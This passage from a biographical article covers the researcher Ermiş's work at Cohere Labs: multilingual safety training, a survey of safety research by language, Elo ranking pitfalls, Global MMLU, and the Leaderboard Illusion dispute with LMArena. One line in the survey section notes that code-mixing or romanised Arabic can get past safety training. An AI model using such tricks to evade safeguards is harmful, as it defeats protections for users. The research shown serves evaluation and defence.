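The gains also varied by language. With the combined method, harmful answers to the original human-written prompts fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi. They fell by only 32% in French, where local harm increased. The team suspects that training helps most in languages that were scarce in the base model's data.

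With the combined method, training on local examples alone reduced global harm by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for global examples alone and 64.3% for both kinds together. Training on one kind of harm evidently helps with the other, but it isn't clear why adding global examples should make a model worse at handling global harm. GPT-4 judged these results too, and Aakanksha and colleagues say that it may be poorly calibrated for local harm. They also note that their harm categories are incomplete and that a fixed set of prompts becomes outdated as harmful content changes.

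Ermiş also worked on multilingual models more generally. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), listed among Ermiş's publications, found that merging separately trained safety and general-purpose models usually worked better than training one model on mixed data. Odumakinde, Ermiş, Hooker and colleagues (2025) proposed multilingual arbitration, which draws training examples from whichever of several models is strongest for a given case. They reported the largest gains in languages with little data. Ermiş's other work includes a parameter-efficient mixture of experts, which combines small specialized modules instead of full-sized ones, and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model family. The lab followed Aya Expanse with Aya Vision, which also handles images.

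### Counting the languages in safety research

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) then examined how much safety research covers languages other than English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, they searched abstracts from Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024 for the words "safe" or "safety". They labelled nearly 300 papers by hand for topic and language, then discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, leaving a little over 200.

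English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Research on other languages grew too, but more slowly. Nearly ten times as many papers covered English as Chinese, the next most common language. Other languages mostly appeared in large comparisons. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in just one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% did not name the language they studied, while all the other papers did.

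The survey proposes three directions for research. One is better evaluation, including reporting a model's score in its worst language as well as its average. In results that Yong and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT had a higher average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. Tests should also cover the ways people write, such as mixing languages or typing Arabic in Latin letters, since both can get past safety training.

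Another direction is to create training data that reflects local cultures. A model could critique and revise its own answers according to written principles. Linguists, anthropologists and AI researchers would develop these principles together, and native speakers would check them. A third direction is to find out why some safety training carries over between languages and some doesn't. Reducing toxicity in one language often reduces it in others, but teaching a model to refuse harmful requests carries over less reliably. Researchers could study the model's internal workings or trace its behaviour back to particular training examples.

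Yong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed work published outside ACL venues and made labelling errors, although pairs of annotators agreed well. Their keyword search would also have missed two of Ermiş's papers from an ACL conference, *Goodtriever* and the Perspective study, because neither abstract contains "safe" or "safety". The survey is therefore better evidence of the imbalance between languages than of the total amount of research. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that this survey and similar ones followed no formal protocol for systematic reviews and grouped African languages under a generic "low-resource" label.

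Ermiş also co-wrote two papers for policymakers. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, December 2024) recommends addressing multiple languages throughout training, reporting which languages a model covers, and hiring annotators from different cultures. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2025) identifies three barriers: the cost of good data, unequal access to computing power, and the variety of dialects and cultures within a language. Its recommendations include funding long-term annotation in endangered languages and giving researchers in underserved regions more computing power.

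## Model evaluation, leaderboards and present role

The Perspective study had shown that a change in the measuring tool can alter a ranking even when the models stay the same. From late 2023, Ermiş worked on four studies of other ways language model evaluations go wrong. Fadaee and Hooker co-wrote all four.

### Ratings and the order of matches

In many evaluations, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Researchers often use the Elo rating system from chess to turn these choices into a ranking. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the system suits language models, whose ability stays the same from match to match, unlike a chess player's.

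Each model has a rating R. For a match between A and B, the system first calculates A's expected score, E_A, and then updates A's rating:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K controls how far one match can move a rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose models A and B both start at 1,400, K is 32, and each wins two of four matches. If A wins the first two, its rating rises to 1,416 and then to 1,430.5. The second win adds fewer points because A is now the favourite. For the same reason, A loses more points in its two defeats, 18.8 and 17.1, and finishes on 1,394.7 to B's 1,405.3. If B wins the first two matches and A the last two, A finishes ahead by the same margin.

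Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled the results up to 10,000 times. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, its lead was stable. When the models were nearly equal, a single ordering could put the weaker one ahead, and a larger K made this worse. Average ratings stabilized after about 100 orderings, so they recommend averaging over at least that many. With real votes, Flan-T5-XXL had a stable lead over a smaller Flan model, winning 64% of their comparisons, but the ratings of two Dolly models that split their votes 51 to 49 depended on the order.

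Elo also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A is better than C, even if A and C have never met. Boubdir and colleagues warn that this need not hold, especially for closely matched models. Their simulations tested a related point, whether the ratings recover the order A, B, C when A and C never play. In one case, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, even the average over 100 orderings put C (1,361) above B (1,343), because B had lost many points to A, whom C never played, and the ratings moved too slowly to correct for this. With K = 16, the order was right. A finished above C in every simulation, so the results are better evidence that Elo can misorder closely matched models than that C can overtake A. They also make K harder to choose, because the paper suggests a small K for closely matched models, but here the small K ranked B and C wrongly.

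Human votes are expensive, and many comparisons end in a tie. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, a companion paper released a month earlier, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that would produce fewer ties between two models. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the words of its own answer, using measures that included the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ermiş had used in Istanbul for tensor factorization. The 20% of prompts with the largest differences produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random sample. One useful prompt asked for a sentence with "kitchen", "sit" and "table", and one model described a man sitting at a table in a kitchen while the other described the kitchen sitting at the table.

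Choosing prompts to avoid ties reduces the number of votes needed to find the better model. But these prompts can't be used to measure how often two models are equally good, and the method needs word probabilities that some commercial models don't provide.

### Global MMLU

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test in English, with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers often machine-translate it to test models in other languages, but this can introduce errors and keeps the questions about American law and history. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with a new version in 42 languages. Ermiş and Hooker were the paper's principal senior advisors.

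The team began with Google Translate and added as much human work as it could:

| Source of the text | Languages |
|---|---|
| Original English | 1 |
| Machine translation edited by paid professionals | 4 |
| Professional translations released by OpenAI | 10 |
| Machine translation partly edited by community contributors | 11 |
| Machine translation only | 16 |

The paid professionals worked on Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Native speakers from the wider research community covered languages such as Amharic, Turkish and Vietnamese. A language counted as community-translated if it had at least 50 human-translated questions. The native speakers edited an average of 362 questions per language, so most of the test in those languages is still unedited machine translation.

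To measure cultural bias, 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people checked each question. The team labelled a question culturally sensitive if at least half of them thought it required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and culturally agnostic otherwise. The team then applied the labels to the translations.

By this definition, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

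Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on each group of questions and compared those rankings with the ranking on all 2,850. Models changed rank an average of 3.4 times per language on the culturally agnostic questions and 5.7 times on the culturally sensitive ones. In languages with plentiful data, the averages were 3.3 and 6.8. The researchers recommend that developers report the two scores separately.

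Culture may not explain the whole difference. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one, while the ranking on only 792 sensitive questions is more affected by chance. More than half of the sensitive questions also come from the humanities, whereas 45% of the agnostic ones come from science, technology and mathematics, so a model could move up because it is better at history than at physics.

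The mix of subjects also affects the scores. In the full test, models did better on the sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to models being better at the humanities and social sciences. In Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind in 15 languages, models did worse on the sensitive questions, and their scores varied more between languages.

A later study of translated tests, *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026), lists *Global MMLU* among the papers of the 2025 ACL conference in Vienna.

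### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, lets anyone enter a prompt and vote on two anonymous answers. It first used Elo ratings, then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive strength π and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at π_i / (π_i + π_j). This method fits all the votes together, so their order doesn't matter, but it relies on the published results being a fair sample of each model's matches.

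*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, did not compare models on equal terms. Ermiş was one of the paper's 13 authors, who came from Cohere and six other institutions. Cohere had an interest in the result, because its models compete on the leaderboard. The paper says the study began after the team noticed that Cohere's Aya Expanse model was getting fewer matches than proprietary models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

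The team combined records of about 2 million matches, covering 243 models from 42 providers, with its own experiments. Its main objection was to private testing, which let a provider enter several unreleased versions under code names and publish only the best. The team counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. These counts are approximate because the team identified the makers by asking the models who had built them.

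Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. The team demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Access to data was also unequal. A provider that hosts its own model can collect every prompt the model receives on the site, so more matches mean more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of matches, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

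To see whether Arena data helps, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, as judged by GPT-4o. MMLU scores fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%, so the benefit seems specific to prompts like those on the site.

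The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of the others. Removing a model freezes its record while the questions keep changing. The share of non-English prompts, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four.

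### The reply and later changes

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring any provider. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many versions as the system had room for. LMArena counted nine unreleased models, including vision models, that Cohere had tested in 2025. Singh and colleagues had counted four on the main leaderboard, all entered for their experiments. They had found no private tests by academic labs, which suggested to them that only some providers knew about the option.

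The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. LMArena objected that the gain in the paper's simulation depended on its assumption about how much the versions would vary. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrived.

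LMArena was right that the scores of the two identical models were within the margin of error, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that picks the higher score benefits from that error. A better answer is that new votes gradually remove the part of a lead that was due to luck, though not the part due to real differences between versions. LMArena considers it useful for providers to find their best model by testing several versions, but the practice still favours those that test the most.

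Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, criticized the operators' first response, a tweet, for avoiding the issue of selective publication. He added that the hidden scores would have helped people judge how well the companies were doing.

Some of the other disputes were narrower than they looked. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the site's activity, not 8.8%. But the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and including open-weight models, at 29.7%, brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the reported 112% improvement in win rate does not apply directly to the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the site's.

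*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. The table compares them with *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the 30 April 2026 policy of Arena, which was called LMArena until January 2026.

| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Providers see private results first and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but the system's capacity may restrict testing |
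| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No equal shares; reasons for retirement include newer versions and cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose matches that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances, with more matches for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Only the last recommendation was fully adopted. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena set 15 June 2025 as the start date for the list and promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July 2025, though the 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data". Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. It also says it adjusts its calculations so that unequal numbers of matches don't bias the scores. Arena was still adding entries to its public *Leaderboard Changelog*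 in October 2026.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The abstract of that version keeps the main figures but no longer mentions Meta, Google or OpenAI.

### Present role

Hooker, the head of Cohere Labs, announced in summer 2025 that she was leaving and stayed through September. BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup* covers her next company, Adaption Labs. Cohere promoted Fadaee, by then a staff research scientist, to head of the lab. BetaKit reported that Joelle Pineau, who had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, would oversee Cohere Labs as Cohere's chief AI officer.

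Ermiş co-wrote *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, March 2026) with 25 others. The paper presents a family of small models, with 3.35 billion parameters, for more than 70 languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, September 2026) extended Tiny Aya to reason in the language of the user's question instead of defaulting to English. Fadaee and Kreutzer worked on that paper, but Ermiş is not an author.

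Ermiş's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists Ermiş as a member of the Cohere Labs organization and shows an update to the lab's Global MMLU Lite dataset 15 days earlier. The page is undated but probably dates from the spring of 2026 or later, because it shows Ermiş's upvote from about a year earlier for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which was released in April 2025. The profile is more direct evidence that Ermiş still worked at the lab than authorship of *Tiny Aya*, since Hooker is also an author of that paper and had already left. Neither the profile nor the papers give Ermiş's job title, so the exact position is unknown.
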